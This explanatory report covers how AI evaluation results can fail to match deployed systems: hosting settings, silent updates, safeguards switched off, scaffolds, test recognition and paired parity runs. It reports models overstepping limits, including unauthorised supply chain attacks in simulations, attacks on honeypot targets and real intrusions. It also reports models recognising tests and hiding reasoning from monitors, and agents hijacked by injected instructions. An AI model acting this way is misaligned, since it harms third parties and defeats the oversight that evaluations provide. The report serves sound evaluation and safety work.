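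**Chat formatting.** Developers train a model on conversations in a fixed layout, with markers that separate the user's words, the model's reasoning and its tool calls. The host has to convert each request into that layout. OpenAI's *Verifying gpt-oss implementations* warns that a wrong layout at least makes tool use worse. The gpt-oss models can also call a tool in the middle of their reasoning, and then need to receive that reasoning again with the tool's result. On a test of tool use, Artificial Analysis found hosts that scored 22%, compared with 37% for the reference.

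**Sampling settings.** Hosts set a model's temperature, which controls how random its word choice is, and its top-p, which limits the choice to the most likely tokens, such as those that together make up 95% of the probability. Users of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model made by Moonshot AI, kept reporting odd benchmark scores, and Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* says that a significant portion of these came from wrong settings of this kind. Moonshot now enforces a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 on its own service when the model is reasoning. It also publishes a test for other hosts. EvalScope's *Kimi-Vendor-Verifier (Param Compliance)* explains that part of this test sends wrong values to check that the host rejects them.

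**Limits on length and effort.** Some hosts cut replies short before the model has finished reasoning. When running GLM-5.2, the hosts with the tightest limits scored half the reference score or less on hard academic questions. Epoch AI found that some hosts' real limits were lower than advertised. It also found that Amazon's service did not receive the correct effort setting when requests came through OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to many hosts. Low, medium and high effort all performed the same.

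Length and effort limits are also the easiest of these causes to spot, because they affect the token count. The lowest-scoring hosts of GLM-5.2 and gpt-oss-120b produced roughly half as many tokens as the reference. Other differences may be harmless. *DiFR* (2025), which compared five hosts of a small Llama model with a reference, cautions that a host's output may differ only because the host uses another valid chat layout.

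### What a customer can find out

To match a test result to a live service, a customer needs to know exactly what is running. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, looked for this information at nine AI developers. All nine gave their models dated or numbered names, but none published enough for an outsider to trace a reply from the service to the evaluation of the version that produced it. One researcher scored the developers using public documents and standard access, and a second checked the evidence.

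Many customers use an alias, a general model name that the developer can switch to a newer version. DeepSeek has offered "deepseek-chat" since May 2024 and has replaced the model behind it several times. Only two of the nine developers published a list of the versions their aliases currently referred to. Six developers had terms of service that restricted or might discourage benchmarking.

A dated name helps, but it specifies only the model, so the developer may still change the classifiers, the routing or the computing allowed for each reply. *compar:IA* (2026) describes a similar problem with the French government's model-comparison website, which cannot verify whether a commercial model's reply comes from the model alone. It also says that some hosts may serve compressed open models without disclosing it.

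Customers can still watch for changes from outside. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) sent short requests to 189 services every hour for more than four months and recorded next-token probabilities. It found 37 suspected changes at 29 of the services. Two hosts, Lambda and Nebius AI, would not give details, though Nebius said that it makes changes regularly. Of the suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models, so public weights don't guarantee that a hosted model will stay the same. A change in probabilities is a reason to rerun the evaluation, but does not by itself mean that quality has fallen.

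These checks can be cheap. *Forty Questions* (2026) describes an audit of 104 services that cost $7.20 in total. The auditors asked each service 96 questions with one-word answers, four times each, and compared the answers with the usual answers of 94 known models. They also compared each service with other hosts of the same model on the same day. By contrast, Moonshot's full test of a host takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight processors each.

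### What each check would have caught

The judgments in this table are inferences from the accounts above.

| Mismatch | Exact version and settings in every result | Staff use the public release | Evaluations on the live service | Gradual release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick and o3 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Lower effort in Claude Code | Yes | Perhaps | Yes | Perhaps |
| Deleted reasoning | No | Perhaps | Only with an hour's pause | Perhaps |
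| Brevity instruction | No | Perhaps | Yes, if varied enough | Perhaps |
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | No | By luck | Yes, if sensitive enough | No |
| Stray Thai words | No | By luck | Yes, with a specific test | Perhaps |
| Azure's ignored effort setting | No | No | Yes | No |

A useful label for a result would be "Opus 4.6, in Claude Code 2.1.101, at high effort, on 12 April 2026". It shows readers that the score does not apply to a product with medium effort. But the label records only the settings requested, and an Azure customer would have written "high effort" in good faith. The label therefore needs a check that the service applied the setting, such as a count of the tokens it produced.

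Having staff use the public release takes little effort and exposes them to the long, interrupted sessions that evaluations leave out. But whether they notice a rare fault depends on luck, and Anthropic's staff missed the deleted reasoning even when they tested the public version. Someone also has to record the complaints and compare them with the dates of recent changes.

Evaluations on the live service find the most faults, provided they use the same route as customers' requests. Tests sent directly to the servers after September 2025 could not have found the faults in Claude Code, because those were in the program built on top of the servers. The tests also have to include awkward conditions, such as an hour's pause, a very long reply or a tool call in the middle of the reasoning. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti and Oyinloye (2026) suggest grouping tests by what could go wrong for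 the customer, and found in a small trial that such tests revealed losses that did not show in an overall score.

A gradual release would have limited the number of people affected, but whether staff noticed a fault would have depended on what they compared. For the deleted reasoning, answer quality was probably the wrong measure. Anthropic believes the same fault made customers use up their allowances faster, because the system could no longer reuse text it had already processed. Comparing how much processing the old and new versions did in sessions that had been idle might have exposed the fault within a day. The misrouting grew after a traffic change that engineers considered routine, so a careful release of new models or prompts would not have covered that change.

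### When to evaluate again

European AI rules require developers to respond to "material" or "substantial" changes but, as Abraham and Bucknall point out, often leave those words undefined. They propose three kinds of trigger for disclosure or a new evaluation: a change in what the system can do, a drift in its behaviour, and a change to one of its components. The components include prompts, classifiers, tools and routing as well as the model. The Grok episode of July 2025, which xAI blamed on code that ran before the model, would have met the third trigger.

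The travel company might turn this into a list:

| Event | What to run again |
|---|---|
| The supplier releases a new version, or an alias moves | Every test |
| Somebody edits the prompt, tools, scaffold or effort setting | All booking tests, with and without the edit |
| The company changes host, or the host changes its software | Tests of tool calls, long replies and sampling settings |
| Somebody changes a classifier | Safety tests, and ordinary requests that it might wrongly block |
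| A daily check finds different answers, with no known cause | The daily check again, then every test if the difference remains |
| Complaints rise | The customers' own requests, on the public version |

The company controls its own prompt and scaffold, so it can require them to pass the tests before release. Chishti and Oyinloye call this a compatibility gate. The company can't do this when a supplier changes its service unannounced, so it has to rely on the daily check. If the supplier offers a dated version, the company should use it and move to the next one only after testing.

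Running every test after every edit would be too slow for a company that edits its agent's prompt each day. It could run a short set of tests on each edit and the full set once a month. In both cases, it should compare the agent with the version that last passed the full set. If the company compares each edit only with the day before, ten edits that each lower the score by half a point will all look harmless, and customers will have an agent that scores five points lower than the version that passed.

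## Choosing settings for a safety evaluation

The travel company wants its tests to match what customers will get. A safety evaluation, which estimates the harm an AI system could do or help someone else do, may have a different aim. Evaluators sometimes switch safeguards off on purpose, or ask the developer for a version of the model without safety training, depending on what they want to learn.

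| Question | Settings | What the result does not show |
|---|---|---|
| What could the model do if its safeguards failed? | The released model with its safety training, but no classifiers, monitoring or access limits | How often the safeguards would fail |
| What can users get from the product? | The released model with all its safeguards and default instructions | What an attacker could do after getting round the safeguards |
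| What is the model capable of? | No safeguards, and no safety training | Whether the released model would agree to do it |
| How often does the product cause harm in ordinary use? | The full product, on a fair sample of real tasks | How it behaves in rare or hostile situations |

Safety training makes capability harder to measure. If a released model declines to explain how to make a poison, the evaluator can't tell whether it is unable to answer or was trained to refuse. For a model with private weights, only the developer can supply a version that answers. METR (2026) received from OpenAI both the final GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version, whose name suggests fewer built-in restrictions.

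Descriptions of these settings can be imprecise. OpenAI says AISI disabled the cyber classifiers in its July tests "to measure underlying capability". But turning off a classifier doesn't undo safety training, so such a test can still understate what the model can do.

### What AISI counted in its test of GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, AISI published a test of how often GPT-6 Astra, running inside a sealed simulation, completed a supply chain attack on targets outside the scope of the exercise. Such an attack slips harmful code into software that other people install. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed one in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, while GPT-5.5 never did.

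Neither 29.2% nor 6.3% is a rate for the public product, for several reasons:

- AISI had switched off the classifiers that are designed to block this activity.
- The task was unusual. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that AISI gave the model a summary of earlier failed attempts, after which it proposed the unauthorised attack. Few customers create such a situation.
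- Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval. A person might have said no.
- The model may have noticed that its surroundings were simulated, which AISI considers the main limitation of the results.

The comparison between the models is better evidence than either figure alone, because it doesn't depend on how common such tasks are. Unclear instructions don't fully explain the attacks. AISI rewrote them to say that only the listed, local systems were in scope, and Astra still occasionally completed an attack.

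### One test with and without the default instructions

The best way to find out how much a setting matters is to run the same tasks with and without it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) does this for a set of workplace tasks, such as handling e-mail and sales records, with deliberately ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. By default, users get a confirmation policy, a set of instructions telling the model when to ask for approval, for example before a purchase. The table shows how often each model caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised payment or a data leak.

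| Setting | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the policy | 19.7% | 13.5% | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| With the policy | 7.2% | 5.7% | 8.0% | 3.0% |

The policy cut Sol's rate of unintended outcomes by 10.8 points, and its unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0% to 7.4%. The policy changed Astra's rate by only 0.4 points. Someone who tested both models without the policy would conclude that Sol was more than five times as likely as Astra to cause an unintended outcome, but for users with the default settings it was less than three times as likely. The tasks were meant to be difficult, so even the rates in the second row are not the rates for ordinary office work.

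### How scaffolds change safety scores

Many safety benchmarks put questions directly to a model, although companies often use the model inside a scaffold. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested whether the scores still hold there. The six models were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 3 Pro, Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek V3.2. Each answered questions directly and in three scaffolds:

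- ReAct, the loop that METR also uses, here came with a calculator, a notepad and a text search.
- In the critic scaffold, a second copy of the model reviews the answer for safety and accuracy, and the first copy may revise it once.
- Map-reduce has the model split the question into parts. Separate copies, called workers, answer the parts, and a final step combines their answers.

The benchmarks covered social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them) and refusals. On the refusal benchmark, a model has to refuse harmful requests but not harmless ones. Gringras analysed 60,112 responses.

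| Arrangement | Safe answers | Difference from direct questions | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 75.9% | | |
| ReAct | 75.1% | −0.8 points | −1.2 to −0.2 |
| Critic | 75.0% | −0.8 points | −1.5 to −0.2 |
| Map-reduce | 68.6% | −7.3 points | −8.1 to −6.4 |

Gringras had decided in advance to treat differences within 2 points as negligible, and the ReAct and critic scaffolds met that standard. Map-reduce produced about one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

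These averages combine large effects in opposite directions. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce changed the average by only 0.4 points, but Opus 4.6 scored 16.8 points lower and Llama 4 scored 18.8 points higher. Map-reduce also lowered the truthfulness score by 19.3 points and raised the refusal score by 8.4. A company that uses one of these models in one of these scaffolds therefore learns little from the average.

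The critic scaffold's measured effect on safety also depends on what counts as a safe answer. Some bias questions describe two people without giving enough information to say which of them did something, so the right answer is "unknown". The critic raised accuracy on these from 96.8% to 98.6%, but lowered it from 84.9% to 67.9% on questions where the text did contain the answer. Reviewing answers for bias may have made the models too reluctant to name anyone.

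#### Whether the models became less safe

Part of the map-reduce effect probably comes from a change in the questions. Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice, and the workers usually received their part of the question without the answer options. Gringras tested five of the models on 200 questions with the options restored to the workers. Four models recovered between 40% and 91% of what they had lost, and Llama 4 recovered nothing.

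In a separate experiment, five models answered the same questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form. Non-sycophantic answers made up 33.7% of the multiple-choice answers and 53.3% of the open-ended ones. On the bias questions, the scores were 94.3% for multiple-choice and 99.2% for open-ended. An answer key scored the multiple-choice answers and an AI judge scored the open-ended ones, so these gaps combine the effects of format and scoring.

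Gringras also calculates that scaffolds explain only 0.5% of the variation in results, compared with 15.1% for the choice of benchmark. The 0.5% is a share of the variation among individual safe-or-unsafe answers, which differ for many other reasons, so it is compatible with a 7-point drop in one scaffold.

#### Limits and other evidence

The near-zero result for ReAct may not apply to commercial agents, because the scaffold had no web search or other outside tools and the models used a tool in only about a quarter of the runs with records. The study covers bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and refusals, but not help with weapons or cyberattacks. Gringras built the testing software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models tested. Without Opus's results, the map-reduce effect shrinks to 5.6 points but remains clear. Gringras asks for an independent replication with software built using a different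 model.

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) found that scaffolds moved one model's capability score by up to 28 points. It summarises the safety effects Gringras reported as small once the question format is held constant, which is fair for the averages but not for individual models. Gringras cites a study by Yin and colleagues that points to larger effects. In its 750 tasks for agents that act in a physical setting, the agent's design affected safety more than the choice of model did.

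OpenAI's confirmation policy also had a much larger effect on Sol than ReAct or the critic had on the average score. One likely reason is that the policy contains direct instructions for avoiding the outcomes that the test counts.

### When a system can recognise a test

A test with the right settings can still mislead if the system behaves differently when it is tested. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused Volkswagen of equipping about 482,000 diesel cars with software that recognised the official emissions test. During the test, the cars ran their full pollution controls. In normal driving, according to the EPA, they emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Repeating the official test would have given the same clean result, but measuring exhaust on ordinary roads exposed the difference.

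Volkswagen's software contained a rule that did this. An AI model might behave differently in tests without anyone intending it, for example if its training rewarded caution mainly in situations that look like tests. Suppose a model recognises a share q of its tests. The rate of bad behaviour that the evaluator sees is then

observed rate = q × t + (1 − q) × u,

where t is the rate when the model recognises the test and u is the rate when it does not. If the evaluator sees 2%, the model recognises 90% of its tests and it never misbehaves in those, u is 20%. That would also be the rate in real use, if the model treats an unrecognised test as real.

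Recognising a test can also make a model look worse. The models that attacked real organisations in 2026 often reasoned that their targets were simulated. If a model is more likely to attack a target it believes is fake, AISI's 29.2% figure could be too high.

An agent can learn a lot from its test environment. In April 2026, AISI described putting OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on its own research platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of the human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the research.

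Careful design can make a test much harder to recognise. In late 2025, four leading models, including GPT-5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, did little better than chance when asked to distinguish transcripts of a realistic coding test from those of real coding sessions. Newer models may do better, so evaluators have to repeat this check with each new model.

Developers can also look in a model's written reasoning for signs that it recognises a test. OpenAI tracks "verbalised metagaming", in which a model reasons about how somebody will grade, reward or monitor it. This measures only what the model writes, and OpenAI reports that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. A drop in written mentions of testing would therefore be weak evidence that a model recognises fewer tests.

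### Tests built from real use

Evaluators can make their tests more realistic by drawing tasks from real use. OpenAI does this in two ways, which support different conclusions. One is its Production Benchmarks, which use conversations resembling difficult ones from its live services, including cases that earlier models handled badly. OpenAI runs these benchmarks without safeguards and warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic.

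OpenAI also simulated how Astra would behave on coding tasks from its own staff, and looked for misaligned behaviour by examining the model's reasoning. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports 34 serious flags for Astra (about one in 1,600 tasks) and 73 for Sol (about one in 740) over 54,218 tasks.

These results are easier to judge beside the others for the same two models:

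| Test | What it counted | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's simulation, classifiers off | Completed supply chain attacks | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| OpenAI's honeypot test, cyber safeguards off | Substantial attacks on a planted target outside the task | 55.4% | 0% |
| OpenAI's workplace tasks, default policy | Unintended outcomes | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| OpenAI's simulation of staff coding tasks | Serious flags | 0.13% | 0.06% |

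The tests count different things, so percentages in different rows can't be compared directly, but the order of the two models can. Astra did worse than Sol in AISI's test and better in all three of OpenAI's. The classifiers can't explain this reversal, because they were off in both the AISI test and the honeypot test.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, argues that the pattern fits a "whack-a-mole approach" in which training fixes particular failures without resolving the underlying problem. It points out that Astra's advantage in the workplace tasks is two to three times, much smaller than in the honeypot test. That ratio holds only with the confirmation policy; without it, the advantage is about 5.5 times.

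OpenAI built the honeypot test after its models broke into Hugging Face, but says it did not create similar training environments to target the test. It does penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other training tasks. The post's explanation is plausible, but the results can't establish it because the tests differ in too many ways, including AISI's automated replies. The results do show that a model that does well in one test of staying within scope may not do well in another.

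The simulation of staff tasks is probably the closest of these tests to ordinary use, but OpenAI warns that its own employees use Codex differently from outside customers. Astra had fewer flags overall, but more for searching for login credentials. Because the flags depended on Astra's written reasoning, some of the drop could reflect reasoning that reveals less.

Realistic tests also need to be very large. If one task in 1,600 produces a serious flag, a sample of 500 tasks would contain none about 73% of the time, and an evaluator would need about 4,800 tasks for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. So evaluators also use situations designed to provoke bad behaviour. These can reveal a problem with far fewer runs, but they can't show how common it is.

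### Whether tests without safeguards exaggerate the risk

On 1 December 2026, AISI reported that two OpenAI models had taken control of Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public model has stricter protections.

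OpenAI's reply is a fair objection to reading the result as a measure of what a customer can do. Other settings also made the attack easier. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that no security staff defended the network, one Windows protection was off, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the results as "proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organization today", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

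Testing without safeguards can overstate what the public can obtain from a model, but other settings may have held these models back. AISI says that a better scaffold, a bigger budget or a human guiding the agent could improve the results. It therefore treats the results as the models' minimum capabilities, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

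The main argument for such tests is that safeguards fail. According to the UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, every system AISI had tested was vulnerable to some kind of bypass. Safeguards are improving, however. The time AISI's testers needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between model generations.

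Attackers can also try more than once. If each attempt gets past the safeguards with probability f, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

With f at 1%, a hundred attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success. A provider can lower that chance by closing suspicious accounts, which limits n. Because the chance depends on n, evaluators should report how many attempts the attackers had when they give a result with safeguards on. For example, in a test of whether hidden instructions in web pages and files could hijack an agent, OpenAI reports a success rate of 8.5% within 15 attempts for a version of Astra with safeguards, compared with 27.0% for Sol.

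Safeguards may also be absent altogether. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without its classifiers. AISI found in 2026 that recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. A result for a closed model without safeguards may therefore indicate what anyone will be able to run several months later. Evaluators also run models without safeguards, and in the 2026 incidents, models in a configuration that no customer could buy harmed real organisations.

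These arguments justify testing without safeguards, but they don't justify reporting the result as the product's risk. The most useful evaluation runs the same tasks with safeguards on and off. If the model does little harm either way, the safeguards matter less. If it does a lot of harm without them and little with them, safety depends on the safeguards, and the evaluator should try to break them next.

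The travel company mostly needs results measured in its own booking agent with safeguards on. It should also ask the supplier for results with safeguards off, because these indicate what the agent might do if a classifier stopped working.

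## Checking that an evaluation result holds for the deployed system

Suppose the travel company's testers gave its booking agent 500 requests to change a flight, and the agent completed 68% of them correctly. By the time the agent reached the website, the company had moved it to another host, lowered the reasoning effort and edited the prompt. To find out whether the 68% still applies, someone should:

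1. write down the claim that the result has to support
2. make a configuration record for the test and another for the live system
3. list every difference between the two
4. judge which differences could affect the claim
5. measure those differences with parity runs
6. report the size of the difference with its uncertainty
7. say what nobody has measured.

### Starting with the claim

For a deployed system, according to *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026), the central question is which claim a measurement supports, under which conditions and assumptions. The same 500 requests could be good evidence for one claim and poor evidence for another:

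- "The agent completes at least 60% of flight changes." The live score could be several points below 68% without making this false.
- "Model A does better than model B in our agent." A mismatch that lowers both scores equally does no harm.
- "The agent never changes a booking without the customer's consent." No test of 500 requests can establish this. Even if the agent breaks the rule in none of them, the true rate could be as high as 0.6%, or about one request in 170.

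When a claim is vague, people argue about what the result means. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) describes the reaction when AI agents at Anthropic built a C compiler, a program that translates C code into a form a computer can run. Enthusiasts saw months of expert work done in days, while critics compared the compiler with what a competent engineer would have produced. The project was strong evidence that agents can work productively for a long time, but weaker evidence that their software is good enough for live use.

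In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) advises evaluators to write and approve their experiment plan, and even a draft report, before they start to set up the model. This makes it harder to adjust the claim later to fit the score.

### Two configuration records side by side

For each run, NAAIMES tells evaluators to record the model version, the host, the exact version of the test code and every setting, including prompts and scoring rules. They should also note whether safeguards were on, and why, and label each log as a trial or a final run. The same list works for a live system. The travel company's two records might look like this:

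| Setting | Evaluation, 3 March | Live agent, 17 March |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Dated version of 10 February | General name, pointing to the version of 10 February |
| Host | The model's developer | A cloud company |
| Reasoning effort | High | Medium |
| System prompt | Version 14 | Version 16, which adds "keep replies under 80 words" |
| Tools | Flight search, booking changes | The same, plus refunds |
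| Step limit | 50 | 20 |
| Classifiers | Off | On |
| Flights and fares | Copy saved on 1 March | Live |
| Customers | Simulated by another model | Real people |
| Log storage | Test server | Live server |

The live column should come from the running system.

All ten rows differ, but the company can deal with several of them easily. It can ignore the log storage. The model is the same for now, but the company should replace the model's general name with the dated one.

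The testers can estimate the effect of the step limit from logs they already have. If nine of the 340 requests the agent completed took more than 20 steps, the lower limit alone would reduce the number of completed requests by about nine, and the completion rate by about 1.8 percentage points. They can estimate the effect of the classifiers by running the saved requests and replies through them and counting how many they block.

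Differences in host, effort, prompt and tools are harder to judge without testing, because measured effects of such settings range from nothing to tens of points, so they need a parity run. The last two differences that matter, live fares and real customers, can't be included because a parity run has to use the same tasks on both sides.

### Working through a parity run

If the company can run all its tests on the live system, it can use those scores and doesn't need the harness. Often, though, the full set is too slow or expensive to run live, or the supplier ran the tests. In those cases, a parity run on some of the tasks indicates whether the other results are likely to hold for the live system.

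The company sends the same 500 requests through both the evaluation harness and the deployed configuration. In the deployed configuration, the requests take the same route as customers' requests, but a simulated airline receives the bookings. Both runs use the saved fares and the same simulated customer.

| | Deployed configuration solves it | Deployed configuration fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
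| Evaluation harness solves it | 300 | 40 | 340 |
| Evaluation harness fails | 22 | 138 | 160 |
| Total | 322 | 178 | 500 |

The scores are 68.0% and 64.4%, so the deployed configuration does 3.6 points worse (Δ = −3.6). Only the 62 tasks with different results contribute to this difference. If b is the number that only the harness solves, c the number that only the deployed configuration solves and n the number of tasks, the drop and its approximate 95% interval are

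(b − c)/n ± 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

With b = 40, c = 22 and n = 500, this gives 3.6 ± 3.1 points, or about 0.5 to 6.7. The deployed configuration is therefore probably worse, but the loss could be as small as one request in 200 or as large as one in 15.

A smaller run can show a similar drop without establishing that the deployed configuration is worse. Suppose the company tries only 100 tasks, of which eight are solved only by the harness and four only by the deployed configuration. The drop is 4.0 points, slightly larger than before, but the interval runs from about −2.7 to 10.7, so the deployed configuration could be anywhere from almost 3 points better to almost 11 points worse.

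The company can estimate the number of tasks a run needs, n, with n ≈ 3.84d/m², where d is the share of tasks that give different results and m is the margin of error it will accept. If d is 12.4%, as in the larger run, a margin of 2 percentage points requires about 1,200 tasks, and a margin of 1 point requires about 4,800.

**Giving the harness and the live agent the same tasks makes the result much more precise.** If the company had given the harness 500 requests and the live agent a different 500, the same two scores would have produced an interval from −2.3 to 9.5 points, because one batch might have been harder. The company would have needed about 1,800 requests on each side to match the precision of the paired run.

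The tasks should also be new to both configurations. If the testers tuned the harness's prompt on these 500 requests, part of the 3.6 points may come from that tuning. NAAIMES advises evaluators to tune their settings on one set of tasks and report results from another. As a starting point, it suggests using 70–80% of the tasks for tuning and 20–30% for the final result.

### Why one run is not enough

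An AI agent can solve a task in one run and fail it in the next with identical settings. Suppose the testers rerun the harness unchanged, and 41 tasks give a different result, 21 in one direction and 20 in the other. If the live agent varies as much, chance could account for about two-thirds of the 62 disagreements in the parity run. The testers therefore can't assume that the new settings broke all 40 tasks that only the harness solved. To find the ones the settings did break, they would have to repeat each of those 40 several times in both the harness and the live system.

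Repeats also narrow the interval, but only up to a point:

| Design | Attempts in total | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 500 tasks, one run on each side | 1,000 | 3.1 points |
| 500 tasks, four runs on each side | 4,000 | 2.2 points |
| 500 tasks, endless runs | Unlimited | 1.8 points |
| 2,000 tasks, one run on each side | 4,000 | 1.5 points |

Rerunning the same 500 requests without limit would still leave a margin of error of 1.8 points, because those requests are only a sample of what customers ask. If the company has new requests, testing them is better than repeating the old ones for the same number of attempts.

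But some repeats are necessary even with thousands of tasks, because the interval doesn't cover anything that affects a whole run, such as a busy host. The testers should alternate between the two configurations so that a busy host affects both, and spread the runs over several days to see how much the results change from day to day.

### Finding the setting responsible

The parity run measures the combined effect of the host, effort, prompt, tools, step limit and classifiers. The testers can change one setting at a time to separate their effects, but this misses settings that do harm only in combination. For example, the agent might do well at medium effort with long replies and at high effort with short replies, but lose track of a booking at medium effort with short replies.

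Testing two settings together requires four combinations, and testing all six requires 64. It takes fewer tests to move half of the settings back to their test values, see whether the drop disappears, and then divide the settings that could still be the cause in half again. This works best when one setting causes most of the drop.

A total close to zero can also hide an easy improvement, for example if a better tool adds four points while a worse host subtracts four.

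### Reporting the result

The company's report could be as short as this:

> On 500 saved flight-change requests, the agent as configured on 17 March completed 64.4% (95% interval 60.2 to 68.6). In the evaluation harness, the agent completed 68.0% of the same requests. The drop of 3.6 points (0.5 to 6.7) is the combined effect of six differences in settings. We have not measured the effect of live fares or real customers.

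The claim that the agent completes at least 60% of flight changes still holds on these requests, but only narrowly. The original figure of 68% no longer describes its performance fairly. If the company had set a limit of 5 points on the drop beforehand, it could not tell from this run whether the agent meets that limit, because the interval for the drop extends to 6.7 points.

The intervals also assume that the 500 requests are a fair sample of what customers send, which may not be true if the testers wrote them. The simple formula makes the intervals too narrow when tasks come in groups, such as 50 requests about one airline. In AI 800-3, NIST proposes generalized linear mixed models (GLMMs), which can estimate the variation between tasks separately from other variation. Based on results from 22 AI models on three benchmarks, NIST reports that GLMMs in many cases quantify uncertainty more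 precisely than current techniques.

To check the result on real customers' requests, the company could have staff judge a random sample of 200 live conversations. A completion rate far below 64% would show that the saved requests were too easy. This wouldn't be a parity run, since the harness doesn't process those conversations.

### What evaluators are asked to disclose

A customer who buys a finished agent usually sees only the score. Zhang and colleagues want every agent score to come with a "Harness Card" that describes seven parts of the harness:

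- the machine, its sandbox and its limits on steps
- the tools
- the text the model sees and how the harness shortens it
- the rules for continuing, retrying and stopping
- the logs
- the checks on the model's output
- the permissions and points where a human has to approve something.

They also say that evaluators should compare models either in one fixed harness or in a grid of at least two models and two harnesses. Even if everybody used one standard harness, they would still want the card, because no harness is neutral. They add that a single standard would discourage people from building better harnesses.

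The card would help a reader see why two scores might differ, but not by how much. It also describes only the test, so a buyer needs a second card for the product. Zhang and colleagues leave open what to do about a developer who tries ten harnesses and publishes the most flattering score. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), another reporting scheme, partly fills this gap with questions about whether the evaluator tested earlier versions without reporting the results, and whether the published results came from a version other than the released one.

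**Customers also need a record they can check later.** Abraham and Bucknall found one host, Replicate, that identifies each deployment by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available, which they argue shows that such records are technically possible. An evaluator can publish the hash beside the score, and a customer can later confirm that the service is running the same files. The hash covers only what the company includes in it, so a company that leaves out its prompt can still change the prompt unnoticed.

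Most developers' records are much less exact. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking", while customers can request a version dated 7 August 2025. According to Abraham and Bucknall, the report doesn't specify which dated version OpenAI tested. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.7 states that the evaluations used the final released version. But some of its dangerous-capability results are the highest from several internal versions, including some without safeguards, so those results don't describe the product.

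### What is binding

NIST's AI 800-2 is voluntary guidance on automated benchmark tests. It covers defining the objective, choosing a benchmark, running the test, and analysing and reporting the result. NIST published a draft in January 2026 and does not appear to have issued a final version by October. The NAAIMES document, from July, still refers readers to the draft. NAAIMES advises outside evaluators to make test conditions as close as practical to those in which people will use the model.

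According to NAAIMES, an appendix to the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. External validity means that test results also hold in the real world, and a parity run is one direct way to provide evidence of it.

The code is voluntary, but it helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act, which is law. The Act requires developers to document their general-purpose models and to evaluate any that pose "systemic risk". The travel company, which only uses such a model, would not normally have these duties. The European Commission's guidelines set a threshold, based on computing power, for when a change to a model is substantial. Abraham and Bucknall point out that this threshold mainly concerns further training and doesn't address many changes to prompts, classifiers or routing.

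FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments* reports that the US government's purchasing agency has drafted a contract clause that would give the government a right to evaluate the AI systems it buys.

| Document | Who would have to follow it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Harness Card | Anyone publishing an agent's score | Researchers' proposal |
| AI 800-2 | Nobody | Voluntary draft |
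| NAAIMES best practice | Nobody | Published advice |
| EU code of practice | Developers that sign it | Voluntary |
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for systemic risk | Law |
| US purchasing clause | Companies that sell AI to the US government | Draft when FedScoop reported it |

The travel company doesn't have to wait for any of these. It can require the supplier, in its own contract, to provide a configuration record with each score, give notice of changes and allow parity runs.

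### When the live system changes, varies or is secret

A product can change every week, leaving a careful comparison out of date before anybody reads it. This is a good reason to put a date and version on every result, and to measure the changes the company expects to make. If the travel company often edits its prompt, it can include five recent versions in the parity run and report the range of results. Results for a new prompt of the same kind will probably fall within or near that range, but results for a new model may not.

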